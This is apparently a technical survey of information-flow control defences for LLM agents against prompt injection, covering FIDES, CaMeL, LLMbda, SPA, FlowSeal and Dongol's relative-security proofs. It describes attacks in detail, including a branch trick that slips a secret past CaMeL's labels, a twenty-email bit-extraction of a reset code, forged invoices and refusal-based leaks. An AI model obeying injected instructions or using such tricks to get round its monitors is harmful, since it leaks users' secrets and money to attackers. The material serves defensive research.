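In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a general way to remove an unwanted incentive. They call a variable delicate, such as a person's political opinions, if it is hard to say what value it should have and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. Under their proposal, training counts only the effects of the agent's actions that do not pass through the delicate variable.

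To do this, the designer chooses a default action and scores every other action as if the delicate variable had the value it would have had after the default. In symbols, the score of action a is

U(a, Z(ā)),

where ā is the default action, Z(ā) is the value of the delicate variable after it, and U is the resulting utility. In the example with posts, let the neutral post be the default. The political post now scores 0.5, because the user's opinion stays as the neutral post would have left it. The neutral post scores 0.6, so the system shows that one.

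A missing arrow in a flow policy means that the influence can't happen, whereas here it still happens but isn't taken into account in training. If the political post had scored 0.7 with the opinion held fixed, the system would still have shown it and made the user angrier. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate variable to be stable, meaning that unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm. They consider this plausible for political opinions but know of no general way to prove it.

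The score also depends on what the user's opinion would have been after a different post. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone can't determine such effects if they extend beyond one time step, so the designer has to rely on a causal model. This problem would affect a Planner trained on months of dealings with the same User. A Planner scored on one plan at a time may avoid it, although someone would still have to measure how the wording of a plan affects the User's judgement.

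## Labelling the output of a language model

The mail assistant's Monitor needs a label for every piece of data it handles. In ordinary code, a tool can determine each label by tracing values from line to line. It can't do this for the Reader's summary, because a trained network has no lines of code that show which words came from which email. The practical alternative is to treat the model as a black box and derive the label of its output from the labels of its inputs.

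### The conservative rule

Suppose the context consists of pieces with labels ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ, and the model produces an output y. A label for y is safe if it is at least as restrictive as the label of every piece that could have affected y. A language model computes each new token from all the text before it, so any piece could have affected any part of the output, and nobody can usually show that a particular piece did not. The label of y must therefore be at least as restrictive as all of them. The least restrictive label that qualifies is their join:

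ℓ(y) = ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ.

The whole output gets this label. If the model outputs a tool call to email the user's manager while a stranger's text is in the context, the manager's name counts as untrusted, even if the model copied it from the user's request.

Costa and colleagues built this rule into FIDES, a program that runs the agent loop and keeps a label on every message, argument and stored value. Each round works as follows:

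1. The program sends the conversation and the tool descriptions to the model. The reply gets the join of their labels.
2. If the reply requests a tool call, the program checks the call against the security policy and runs it only if it passes.
3. The tool's result gets the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and all the stored data the tool may read. Anything the tool may write to gets the same label.
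4. When the result enters the conversation, the conversation's label becomes the join of its old label and the result's.

FIDES normally treats tool descriptions as trusted and public. This assumption may not hold, because outsiders write many of the tools that people connect to agents. *SPA* considers attackers who write malicious tool descriptions. If FIDES labelled such descriptions "untrusted", the model's first output would already be untrusted.

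### How one email blocks everything after it

Suppose the mail assistant used one model instead of the Planner and the Reader. The user asks it to send the manager a summary of the latest emails and then send Ann the user's new phone number. One of the emails is an advertisement from a stranger.

| What enters the context | Its label | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| instructions and request | (T, L) | (T, L) |
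| the advertisement | (U, L) | (U, L) |
| the phone number, from the Store | (T, H) | (U, H) |

Once the advertisement is in the context, every call the model requests is untrusted. The rule that consequential actions must be trusted then blocks both the summary and the message to Ann, although the advertisement has nothing to do with her. Once the phone number is also in the context, the secrecy rule prevents the model from writing even "thank you" to anyone who isn't allowed to know the number.

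The label can't become less restrictive during a conversation, because the model's outputs go back into its context with the labels they received, and a join is never less restrictive than any of its inputs. *GIF* (2026), which proposes a finer way of tracking flows through models, describes this as a severe "overtaint" problem that affects nearly all later context. Starting a new conversation resets the label, but the model then loses everything it learned in the previous one.

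### Hiding results in variables

The model can often handle data without reading it. To forward three emails, for example, it only needs a way to refer to them. FIDES therefore examines each tool result before adding it to the conversation. If part of the result has a label that the conversation's current label doesn't already cover, FIDES stores that part in its own memory and puts a variable name in its place, so the conversation's label stays the same. When the model later uses the variable name as an argument, FIDES substitutes the stored value, with its original label, just before the tool runs.

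A request to send the top three emails to a colleague then takes two calls:

```
read_emails(number=3)
send_message(to=colleague, message=#read_emails_0)
```

The model chose both calls in a trusted context, so the second call is trusted even though the message is not. The policy can therefore require a trusted recipient and still allow untrusted text. The mail assistant works similarly when the Monitor fills the blanks in a plan, except that its Planner never gets anything back. In FIDES, the model still sees every part of a result that wouldn't raise its label, such as a date that the mail server supplied. To allow this, the mail assistant would need an arrow from the Monitor to the Planner that carries only trusted, public data.

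Hidden data can still influence the model through the structure around it. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the agent to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. The program hides the channel names and the text of the messages, but the model can count the variables that hold them. It picks the channel that returned an empty list and adds Alice. Anyone who can post messages could therefore change which channel the model picks, even though none of their text reaches it. To prevent this, a designer has to label the length of the list as untrusted too.

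### A separate reader

Some tasks, such as summarising emails, require a model to read the hidden text. FIDES can pass the variable to a second model that has no tools, so that the main model isn't exposed to the emails. It stores the answer in a new variable, whose label is the join of the conversation's label and the labels of all the variables the second model read. This is the dual-LLM pattern on which the mail assistant's Reader is based, with labels added. The summary may still be false, but its label marks it as untrusted.

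Tasks that are not data independent remain difficult. If the user asks the agent to create a calendar entry for any meeting request in the latest emails, the main model has to find out whether the emails contain one. It can read a variable's contents, but the conversation then takes on that variable's label. FIDES can also restrict the second model to a yes or no answer and let the policy accept it because it is so small. Accepting it is a form of deliberate release.

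Costa and colleagues classified the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, by what they require. The main model needs to see untrusted data in only 5% of office tasks but in about 43% of banking and Slack tasks, often because the task is to follow instructions in a file or on a web page. When the main model must see untrusted data, hiding the data and using a separate reader can't make the task possible under a strict policy.

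Adding more agents could in principle confine untrusted data further, but the result depends on how the designer connects them. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that some features of the graph of agents have a rank correlation of up to 0.96 with how much usefulness the system loses. More densely connected systems lost less usefulness. The study didn't run any language models, so its results leave out the mistakes that real models make when they have to work through variables and intermediaries.

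### Regenerating the answer from a smaller context

Another remedy is to show that the output didn't need the restrictive data. Costa and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Shoaib Siddiqui and others that identifies which messages in the context influenced the model's response, then generates the response again from those messages alone. If the new response is about as useful, the program can keep it and label it with the join of those messages' labels.

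For the message to Ann, the smaller context would contain the user's request and the phone number but not the advertisement. The output's label would then be (T, H) instead of (U, H), and the call would be trusted. Running the model again on this smaller context ensures that it copies nothing from the advertisement, whereas an estimate that the advertisement had little influence could be wrong.

Choosing the messages is still an information flow. If the selection procedure reads the advertisement, the advertisement can affect which other messages remain, and so the new response. A stranger could perhaps make the procedure leave out the user's instruction not to write to Ann before Monday. A strict label for the response would have to include everything the selection procedure read, which brings back the label the method was meant to avoid. The method is therefore safer if the selection uses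 only trusted data, such as the user's request and a list of where each message came from.

*GIF* goes further and measures the size of each flow. A model converts the tokens of a text into lists of numbers called embeddings. The method perturbs the embeddings of one passage and measures how much the output probabilities change. A larger change indicates a larger flow, and a policy could ignore flows below some threshold. The measurement is local, so it covers only small variations around the original text. An attacker can choose entirely different text, so a small value for one advertisement doesn't show that the next will be harmless.

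### What the tests of FIDES measured

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's four simulated environments, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1. The attacker knew which tools the agent had and hid instructions in the data telling the agent to use them. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent loop. Against FIDES without policy checks, 21 succeeded, because nothing prevented the model from opening a hidden variable and then following the instructions in it. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded.

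Two choices by Costa and colleagues limit what the count of zero successful attacks shows. They reviewed the attacks that the benchmark counted as successful and excluded some, including those that only changed the wording of an answer, for example to praise a particular hotel. They also labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could come from data labelled as trusted. This method requires a list of the fields that attacks use, which nobody has outside a benchmark.

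The third reason is that the tested policy was weaker than the rule that a consequential call and all its arguments must be trusted. For payments, it checked only whether the model had chosen the call in a trusted context. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice, the second model can extract an account number from the invoice, and the payment can go through with the number still hidden in a variable. If the invoice is forged, the money would then go to the forger. The policy allowed an ordinary email if either the call was trusted, or the recipients were entitled to the contents and the message had no untrusted links.

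The next table shows the percentage of user tasks completed when there was no attack. The middle column shows the results when the system applies the conservative rule and the policy checks but hides nothing.

| | No protection | Labels and checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, GPT-4o | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel, GPT-4o | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking, GPT-4o | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
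| Slack, GPT-4o | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Mean of the four, GPT-4o | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |
| Mean of the four, o1 | 84.0 | 44.4 | 60.8 |

On average, hiding data recovered 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1. Hiding brought no benefit on the travel tasks because the policy allowed many travel tools in untrusted contexts, and GPT-4o often misused the variables. o1 handled the variables better and completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-4o. Even with o1, FIDES's completion rate was 23 points lower than the unprotected agent's. Costa and colleagues also report a loss of only 6.3 points with the policy checks switched off for both.

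### Explicit secrecy

For secret data, Costa and colleagues prove a formal guarantee called explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. It covers the data that the agent moves but not what an observer can infer from the agent's decisions.

Consider one particular sequence of steps that an agent might take. Its total effect on the stored data is a function g, which turns the data before the steps into the data after them. Two sets of stored data, d₁ and d₂, look the same to an outsider if their public parts are equal, written d₁ =_L d₂. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, whenever a run that starts from d₁ has the effect g,

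d₁ =_L d₂ implies g(d₁) =_L g(d₂).

The same function g appears on both sides, so the definition concerns what would happen to d₂ if the agent took the same steps, even if it would really have taken different ones.

Suppose the Store holds the user's secret bank balance and two public leaflets, and the agent sends Ann the first leaflet if the balance is over $10,000 and the second if it isn't. In a run with a high balance, g copies the first leaflet into Ann's mailbox, and it would do so for any balance, so the agent satisfies explicit secrecy. But Ann can tell from the leaflet whether the balance is over $10,000. Noninterference compares the agent's actual runs with high and low balances, so it forbids this agent. If the agent copied the balance itself into a message, g would give different public results for different balances, so explicit secrecy would forbid that too.

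Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy, the weaker property, because noninterference would in effect forbid any tool call with a publicly visible result after any call that reads a secret. Older systems that track data on phones and in browsers also commonly use explicit secrecy. It is riskier for a language model, because whoever controls the model's context can make it encode a secret in a long series of innocent-looking choices. The proof also treats the model as a deterministic function and leaves out timing.

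### A leak through a branch that doesn't run

It is easy to make mistakes when tracking decisions as well as data. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes one in CaMeL, a system by Edoardo Debenedetti and others. In CaMeL, one model writes a program from the user's request, a second model reads untrusted data for that program, and an interpreter runs the program with labels on its values.

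The interpreter does take account of some decisions. If the program sends an email only when the account balance is above a threshold, the interpreter notices that the decision to send depends on a secret and blocks the email. An attacker can get around this with two extra variables:

```
rich = True
tmp  = True
if balance > threshold:  tmp  = False
if tmp:                  rich = False
if rich:                 send_email(stranger, "rich!")
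```

The interpreter raises a variable's label only when it runs an assignment to that variable. The two cases then go as follows.

| Line | Balance above the threshold | Balance not above it |
|---|---|---|
| first `if` | runs; tmp is False and secret | doesn't run; tmp stays True and public |
| second `if` | doesn't run; rich stays True and public | runs; rich is False and public |
| third `if` | the email goes out | no email |

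In the first case, the variable `rich` is True because the balance is high. Its label is still public, because the interpreter never reached the assignment that would have raised it. J. S. Fenton described this trick in 1974. Garby and colleagues also report a leak in the loop that reruns CaMeL's interpreter after a failure.

The standard remedy is the MILS-AADL rule that a step depending on a secret may not change anything public. Under this rule, the program above would stop at the assignment to tmp whenever the balance is high. Raising the label of tmp at that point isn't enough, because when the balance isn't high, the assignment doesn't run and the label stays public.

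### Labelled conversations in LLMbda

Garby and colleagues apply this remedy to conversations with a model. They define LLMbda, a small programming language based on the lambda calculus, in which every value and the current conversation have labels. The conversation's label is the join of the labels of everything the program has sent to the model, and the model's reply gets the same label. If the reply is program code, the code runs under that label, so everything it computes is at least as restricted as the conversation.

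Two operations let a program keep conversations apart. `fork` runs an expression on a copy of the conversation and afterwards restores the original, and `clear` empties the conversation. A separate reader is then only a few lines of ordinary program:

```
fork (
  clear;
  ask "Summarise this email: " + email )
```

The email enters only the temporary conversation. The summary it returns is still untrusted, but the main conversation keeps its old label. FIDES and CaMeL build the split between two models into the architecture, whereas an LLMbda program can create a separate conversation wherever it needs one. A specification could therefore state only the labels and checks and let the programmer decide how many separate conversations to use.

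The rule about secret branches protects the conversation. In one example, a program tells the model to remember that x is false. If a secret is true, the program then tells the model to set x to true. In either case, it ends by asking the model for x. The interpreter stops the program when it tries to send the second message, because the conversation is public and the decision to send the message depended on a secret. If the interpreter raised the conversation's label instead, the label would rise only when the secret was true. When the secret was false, the model's answer of "false" would be public and would reveal the secret.

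Stopping can also leak information, since an observer may notice that the program never finished. The main theorem permits this leak. It guarantees termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference for every LLMbda program.

### What the theorem guarantees

Because a language model's output is partly random, each input leads to a distribution of probabilities over results. The probabilities may add up to less than one, because some runs never finish or stop at a forbidden step. Take two inputs that differ only in data the observer isn't allowed to see, and let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities that the observer sees result q. Full probabilistic noninterference would require μ = ν. Garby and colleagues require only that some third distribution ω, with a total of at most one, satisfies

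μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q.

In other words, the two distributions could become equal if more of the unfinished runs had finished.

Suppose a program answers A with probability 0.6 and B with 0.3 under one secret, and A with 0.5 and B with 0.4 under another. Under either secret, one run in ten doesn't finish. The smallest possible ω gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. These add up to exactly 1, so the definition allows the difference. If the second secret gave A 0.4 and B 0.5, ω would need a total of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, which is more than the maximum of 1. When every run finishes, μ and ν both add up to 1, and the definition then requires them to be equal.

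Garby and colleagues prove the theorem by constructing ω from a modified program, which replaces a computation with an empty value as soon as its label rises above what the observer may see. The modified program can't depend on the secret, so it gives the same distribution for both inputs. It also produces every result at least as often as the original.

The guarantee is weaker for programs that often stop before finishing. Half the sum of the differences between μ and ν is at most the average probability of not finishing, so a program that nearly always finishes leaks very little in a single run. But a program could answer A half the time under one secret and B half the time under the other, and otherwise stop. An ω that gives each answer 0.5 satisfies the definition, although any answer reveals the secret completely. An agent that frequently breaks its policy and stops could behave like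 this, so the people who run it should count the stopped runs and limit how often anyone can restart it.

All the proofs are machine-checked in Lean, and the interpreter they describe is the same program that calls the model. This closes much of the usual gap between a verified design and the code that runs. The theorem still assumes that the programmer labels data correctly as it enters and that all data sources are inside the program. LLMbda also lets a program deliberately mark untrusted data as trusted, which weakens the trust guarantee but not the secrecy guarantee.

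### Results on the banking tasks

Garby and colleagues wrote Randori, an agent in LLMbda that asks a model for a program and then runs it. Programs often fail at first, and an error message from a real run could carry untrusted data back into the conversation. Randori therefore tests its programs on invented data until one works before running that program on the real accounts.

They tested it on AgentDojo's banking environment, which has 16 user tasks and 9 attacks. Combining each task with each attack, with three repetitions and three models, gives

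16 × 9 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 attacked runs.

Two attacks succeeded in 1,296 runs. In 873 of the runs, the attack needed a tool call that would never appear in a program written for the user's task, so it would normally fail even without labels. Only the other 423 runs, which included both successes, tested the labels.

Both successes occurred with GPT-5.2, on the same combination of task and attack. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. The agent's program had marked the file's contents as trusted, which it had to do to complete the task. When Garby and colleagues removed the ability to mark data as trusted, the agent blocked this attack but completed fewer tasks. With Qwen3.7-plus, for example, it completed 30 of 48 task runs instead of 36.

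Without attacks, Randori with GPT-5.2 also completed 36 of 48, or 75%. CaMeL completed 32 with its policy checks off and 18 with them on. Randori applies only some of CaMeL's policies and can override them by marking data as trusted, so the gap between Randori and CaMeL with checks on doesn't measure the value of better tracking alone. The 95% confidence interval for Randori's 75% is also wide, about 19 points in each direction, because there were only 16 tasks.

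### The cost in completed tasks

Two later systems give further estimates of how much labelling hinders an agent. In *SPA*, a model writes the whole plan before any tool runs, and a checker works out the labels of every value and decision in the plan. If any step breaks the policy, the request fails and the model can't try again, because an attacker could use repeated refusals to steer it towards a plan that passes.

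The labels also persist between requests. If a user asks for an invoice on Monday and says "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday" on Tuesday, the model sees only a description of the stored invoice. The invoice keeps its untrusted label, so the agent can't use the account number in it as the destination of a trusted payment. This prevents the forged-invoice attack that the tested version of FIDES would have allowed, but it also prevents the agent from paying many genuine invoices.

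On AgentDojo, switching on the label checks in *SPA* reduced the share of completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%, and no attacks succeeded. On a version with several requests per session, the share fell from 62.5% to 35.3%, and 0.2% of attacks succeeded. Fewer tasks were completed mainly because the checks rejected plans that pass untrusted data to actions that require trusted data.

The other system, from *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026), addresses a different danger, that outsiders can obtain private information from an agent through ordinary requests, without prompt injection. In one attack, the outsider asks the agent to clean up a list of true and invented records about a person. The agent writes nothing secret, but the outsider can infer that the records it refuses to delete are true. Explicit secrecy wouldn't necessarily rule out such a leak, because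 the agent's choice of which records to delete reveals the information.

Their defence, FlowSeal, labels each sensitive record with its owner and checks every call that writes or shares data. The check runs outside the agent's context, so the outsider can't persuade the model to skip it. When private data may be involved, a separate model call compares the protected records with the outgoing text. This comparison can let harmless text through, whereas the conservative rule would restrict everything the agent wrote after reading a record. However, it also makes the guarantee depend partly on a model's judgement. Across its tests, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items and completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences.

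| System | Test | Completed without label checks | Completed with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES with o1 (Costa and colleagues) | AgentDojo, mean of four environments | 77.6% | 60.8% |
| CaMeL with GPT-5.2 (Garby and colleagues) | AgentDojo, banking | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| Randori with GPT-5.2 (Garby and colleagues) | AgentDojo, banking | always on | 75.0% |
| *SPA* | AgentDojo | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| FlowSeal (Shim and colleagues) | privacy benchmarks | 75.9% (best other defence) | 72.4% |

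Only the two figures within a row for FIDES, CaMeL or SPA show the effect of switching on the checks in one system. Comparing figures in the last column across systems would be misleading, because the systems used different models, tasks and policies. Garby and colleagues give a similar warning about comparisons between papers. FlowSeal's figures can't be compared with the others, because its tests exclude prompt injection and its first figure comes from a different defence.

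In one banking task, the agent must read a file and change a scheduled payment accordingly. FIDES blocks the change because reading the file makes the conversation untrusted. Randori can make the change, though with difficulty, because its program is allowed to declare the file trusted before reading it. Both systems give the file's contents the same label at first. The outcomes differ because the systems' policies allow the agent to do different things about that label.

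## Permitting deliberate releases of information

Randori's program makes an exception to the label rules when it declares a file trusted before reading it. Agents need such exceptions because much of their useful work consists of flows that noninterference forbids. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes a calendar assistant that tells anyone who emails a meeting request when the user is available. Under strict noninterference, what the sender sees cannot depend on the calendar's contents, so the assistant would have to give the same answer whether the user's Tuesday was free or full.

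The mail assistant has a similar problem, because TA-security lets its Monitor pass private records to the Sender without restricting which records are sent, to whom or when. A specification can restrict these releases by naming trusted components that may change labels, or by limiting how much information each exception releases. It can also compare the agent with a version that never obeys a prompt injection, and forbid any leak that occurs only in the real agent.

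### Declassification and endorsement

Declassification lowers the secrecy of a piece of data, and endorsement raises its trust. Both change only the data's label. If the user asks the mail assistant to send Ann a new phone number, the Monitor has to declassify the number for Ann because the Store labels it secret. The release agent in Rushby's smallest diagram does the same job between the repository and the network.

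Naming the component identifies the code to review, but doesn't specify what that code may release. A stricter rule, delimited release, lists the exact results that may go out. For the calendar assistant, the list could contain only the free hours on the requested day. Two calendars with the same free hours that day but different appointments must then look the same to the sender. Dongol points out that the drawback of release policies is that someone has to write one for each task.

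Such a list also doesn't stop a stranger from triggering a permitted release. In 2001 Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers proposed robust declassification, under which an attacker can't influence what a program releases. Costa and colleagues note that a FIDES policy gives a form of this if it requires every consequential call to be trusted but doesn't check who may read the data. Any release then happens without untrusted text in the context, so it was presumably intentional. A user could still tell the agent to send Ann their new phone number, but if a stranger's email asked for the number, the policy would block the call because the email would make it untrusted.

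The calendar assistant fails the same test. It sends the calendar only if a stranger's email is a meeting request, so the stranger influences the release. To permit the release, the designer has to endorse the result of checking whether the email is a meeting request. The assistant therefore needs two exceptions, one for the stranger's influence and one for releasing the user's private data.

### Weakening one half of a label

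LLMbda, the programming language that Garby and colleagues designed for agents, has an explicit operation for endorsement. Its result has the label

c ⊔ (t, s),

where t is the trust level the programmer asks for and s is the secrecy the value already had. The label c belongs to the current step of the program and reflects the data that led the program to take that step. The table shows what happens when a program asks for the level "trusted".

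| Value before | Current step | Value afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (U, L) | (T, L) | (T, L) |
| (U, H) | (T, L) | (T, H) |
| (U, H) | (U, L) | (U, H) |

In the second row, the value becomes trusted but stays secret. In the last row, endorsement has no effect because untrusted data led the program to that step. Endorsements also have no effect in code that a model writes after reading a stranger's email, so the stranger can't use one to make the email trusted.

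Garby and colleagues prove a property they call insulated noninterference. It covers an observer who may see data of any trust level but only up to a certain level of secrecy. For this observer, LLMbda's noninterference theorem holds in full, whatever untrusted inputs an attacker chooses and whatever the program endorses. A careless endorsement can't reveal a secret, though it can still lead the agent to pay the wrong person.

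The proof works for any labels that split into two independent parts. Swapping the parts gives an operation for declassification, which weakens secrecy but preserves the guarantee about trust. A program that used both operations, as the calendar assistant must, would have neither guarantee.

The protection in the last row of the table disappears if the program has already endorsed the attacker's text. Suppose the program endorses a paragraph from an email and then has a model write code based on it. The code runs with a trusted label, so every endorsement in it takes full effect, and whoever wrote the paragraph may have chosen those endorsements. Garby and colleagues suggest a wrapper that permanently marks whatever it endorses and refuses to endorse anything already marked. Model-written code may use the wrapper but not the underlying operation. They have not formally stated what the wrapper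 guarantees.

### Limiting how much an answer can carry

A short answer gives an attacker less to work with than free text. FIDES adds a type to each label and orders the types by how much information they can carry:

bool ⊑ enum ⊑ string.

A bool is a yes or no, an enum is a choice from a fixed list, and a string is any text. A yes-or-no answer extracted from an untrusted (U) but public (L) email has the label ((U, L), bool). A policy can let such an answer influence a consequential action while refusing a string from the same email.

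Costa and colleagues use this for a task from the previous section, in which the agent must create a calendar entry if any of the latest emails asks for a meeting:

1. The agent fetches the emails, and FIDES hides them in a variable.
2. A separate model without tools answers whether they contain a meeting request, with bool as the only permitted output type.
3. The main model reads this answer.
4. If it is yes, the separate model extracts the date, time and participants into another hidden variable.
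5. The main model creates the calendar entry from that variable without reading it.

A stranger can cause a false entry, but the main model reads only one word that the stranger influenced. This limit depends on constrained decoding, in which the software around a model lets it generate only tokens that fit the required type. Costa and colleagues did not test constrained decoding because few of the benchmark's tasks needed it, so the FIDES results are not evidence about this method.

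LLMbda can apply the same idea to endorsement. In one example, a model reads an untrusted email and picks a category from a fixed list, and the agent uses the category as the subject of its reply. The program has to endorse a copy of the model's answer before comparing it with the list. If it checked the original instead, the check would depend on untrusted data, so the next step would have an untrusted label and the endorsement would have no effect. The program releases the endorsed copy only if it is on the list. Otherwise it returns the original, which is still untrusted. This does not work for account numbers, because a list of every possible account number would restrict nothing.

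An answer with n equally available options carries at most log₂ n bits. A yes or no carries log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and a choice from eight categories carries 3. A six-digit code has a million possible values, and

log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9.

Nineteen yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 2¹⁹ = 524,288 codes, but twenty can distinguish 1,048,576, which is enough.

Suppose the separate model's context contains both a six-digit reset code and a stranger's email, and its answer decides whether the agent accepts the stranger's invitation. The stranger sends twenty invitations, using each to instruct the model to answer yes if a different binary digit of the code is 1. Every answer stays within the one-bit limit, but after the twentieth the stranger can work out the code. A busy mailbox receives twenty emails in a morning, so limiting each answer does not limit the total information released in a day.

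The limit works only if the Monitor counts answers for each secret and keeps the count across conversations. After k yes-or-no answers, the stranger's chance of guessing the code on the first attempt is at most 2ᵏ times what it was. With a limit of five answers, it rises from one in a million to at most 32 in a million.

A refusal can also reveal information. Garby and colleagues found a leak of this kind in the loop that reruns CaMeL's interpreter. Whether the policy blocks a run can depend on a secret, so the outcome reveals one bit. Because the loop lies outside the part of the system that tracks labels, an attacker can repeat the process until they have the whole secret.

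The number of bits in an answer doesn't measure the harm it can do. One bit is enough to tell a burglar whether the user is away this week, or to decide whether a large payment goes through. Before allowing an answer of only a few bits, the designer should therefore ask whether the user could accept an attacker choosing it.

### Comparing the agent with one that never obeys

Capacity limits do not depend on what the task is supposed to disclose. Dongol uses the task as the release policy. The method applies to agents that plan before they execute. A trusted planner turns the user's request into a fixed plan before the agent reads any untrusted content. A trusted interpreter then carries out the plan, and a runtime monitor checks every call and every untrusted read.

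The reference agent runs the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never follows instructions in untrusted content. The real agent is relatively secure if it leaks nothing that the reference agent doesn't also leak. The Spectre attacks read secrets by exploiting processors that run instructions ahead of time on a guess. Computer scientists developed the idea of relative security to compare such a processor with one that runs every instruction in order.

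For the precise definition, consider an outsider who supplies the untrusted content and sees the messages that reach it. Two runs leak the pair of secrets (σ₁, σ₂) if

- the private data are σ₁ in one run and σ₂ in the other,
- the outsider supplies the same content in both, and
- the outsider sees something different.

The agent is relatively secure if, whenever two of its runs leak (σ₁, σ₂), two runs of the reference agent that start from the same memory and trusted inputs leak the same pair. The outsider may give the reference agent different content than it gives the real one, as long as both reference runs receive the same content.

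In Dongol's Meeting Reply example, the plan sends the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. A stranger sends an email that contains the instruction "send your calendar" but no meeting request, and the model follows the instruction. The stranger can now distinguish between two possible calendars. The real agent still passes because, although the reference agent would ignore this email, it would have sent the same calendar in response to a genuine meeting request. In Dongol's Reset Code example, the agent also holds a private reset code, and the stranger's injected instruction is to send both the calendar and the code. The real agent fails because it sends the code, which the reference agent would not send in response to any email.

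Relative security concerns only what the stranger can learn. It accepts Meeting Reply because the stranger gained nothing that a polite request wouldn't have obtained. The user might still object, because they authorised replies only to people who ask for a meeting. A simpler rule that calls an agent insecure whenever its model obeys an injected instruction would reject Meeting Reply.

The definition can also accept an agent that reveals more than the plan allows. Suppose the plan lets a stranger submit one guess at a secret six-digit code and learn whether it is right, but an injection makes the agent send the whole code. For any two different codes, the reference agent's replies differ if the stranger guesses one of them. The agent therefore passes, even though the reference agent reveals only whether one guess was right.

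A specification should require Dongol's stricter version, uniform relative security, which closes this gap. Under it, the content supplied to the reference agent may depend on what the outsider did, but not on the secrets. The guess is therefore fixed in advance, so two codes that both differ from the guess look the same to the reference agent, and the real agent fails the condition.

Another theorem connects relative security with delimited release. If the reference agent discloses at most some function δ of the secrets, such as the free hours in a calendar, then a relatively secure agent discloses at most δ too. The designer can therefore check what the plan discloses without considering prompt injection.

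### The fence theorem

A fence is a rule by which the monitor revokes certain tools as soon as the agent reads untrusted content. Dongol proves that a fence makes every plan relatively secure, whatever text the model treats as an instruction, under these conditions:

- The fence revokes every tool that an injected instruction can call, at the first untrusted read.
- No later trusted input gives any of those tools back.
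- Each injected instruction is a single tool call.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. The arguments of an injected call may depend on secrets, but its timing may not depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses.
- The outsider sees the contents and order of the messages that reach it, but not their timing or the monitor's refusals.
- The run ends. For an agent that loops for ever, the model must always return to the plan after a finite number of injected calls.

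The theorem also relies on assumptions about the software that runs the agent, for instance that no call can bypass the monitor. The proof matches each run of the real agent with a run of the reference agent. When the real agent makes an injected call, the monitor silently denies it and the reference agent waits. At all other steps, both agents do the same thing. The outsider therefore sees the same messages from both. This also proves the uniform version.

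The position of the fence is critical. In three of Dongol's examples, the plan itself asks the monitor to lock the tool for sending.

| Agent | Order of steps | What an injected call can send |
|---|---|---|
| Late Fence | read the email, read a secret, lock | the secret and anything in memory |
| Middle Fence | read the email, lock, read a secret | whatever was in memory at the start |
| Early Fence | lock, then read the email | nothing |

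Locking just before the agent reads the secret seems sufficient, but memory may hold private data from an earlier session.

Stale Loop is an example in which a condition fails. It repeatedly posts a private report to the user's own workspace and then reads an email. Each new report restores access to the sending tool while the previous email is still in the model's context, and the model then follows that email's instructions. The loop is safe if it restores access only when it starts a new session with an empty context.

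In Poisoned Variable, the injected instruction is a small program instead of a single call. It copies a secret into a variable that the plan is about to send, and the fence can't stop this because the plan itself makes the call that sends it. Running such programs in a sandbox that discards their writes prevents this. The fence must then cover reads as well. Otherwise a program could request one of two pages on the stranger's server, depending on a secret bit, and the stranger would learn the bit by seeing which page was requested.

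Like SEAgent's rule against sensitive actions after an untrusted read, a fence that revoked the Sender would stop the mail assistant from sending the manager a summary.

### Approving a tool and approving a call

A user's approval can permit the agent to send a message after it has read untrusted content. Two more of Dongol's examples show that the effect of an approval depends heavily on exactly what the user approves. In both, the agent repeatedly reads an email, gets the user's approval for a reply and sends the reply. Its memory also holds private data that the plan never sends.

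In Tool Approval, the user's approval permits the next message, whatever it contains. An injected instruction can make the agent send private data after the user approves a reply but before the reply goes out. The monitor allows the private data through under the user's approval. This uses up the approval, so the monitor then blocks the reply that the user wanted.

A quota has the same weakness because it limits how many messages the agent sends, but not which ones. In Budget Race, the agent may send one message, and the injected call uses up the quota before the planned message is sent. In Budget First, the agent sends the planned message before reading the email, so no quota remains for the injected call.

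In Call Approval, the user approves the exact text of the reply. The monitor allows an injected message only if it is identical to that text, so the outsider receives only the approved reply. Dongol proves this for every injected attempt to send a message, provided that the model eventually stops following injected instructions.

A small leak remains if the outsider can measure time. Suppose the injection tries to send the private data. If the data matches the approved reply, the message goes out one step early. If not, the monitor denies the attempt and the reply leaves on schedule. The timing therefore reveals whether the private data matches the reply.

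In the mail assistant's table of control relations, the User can approve a message. The specification should state that each approval covers one exact recipient and text and is valid only once. This protection still depends on a person reading the message, and Costa and colleagues warn that frequent confirmation requests lead to fatigue.

### Twenty-five verdicts and what they leave out

Dongol's proofs take up about 31,600 lines in 89 files of Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof. Claude Code helped generate them, which matters less than it would for proofs on paper because Isabelle checked them all. People still have to check whether the definitions and theorems express what they should.

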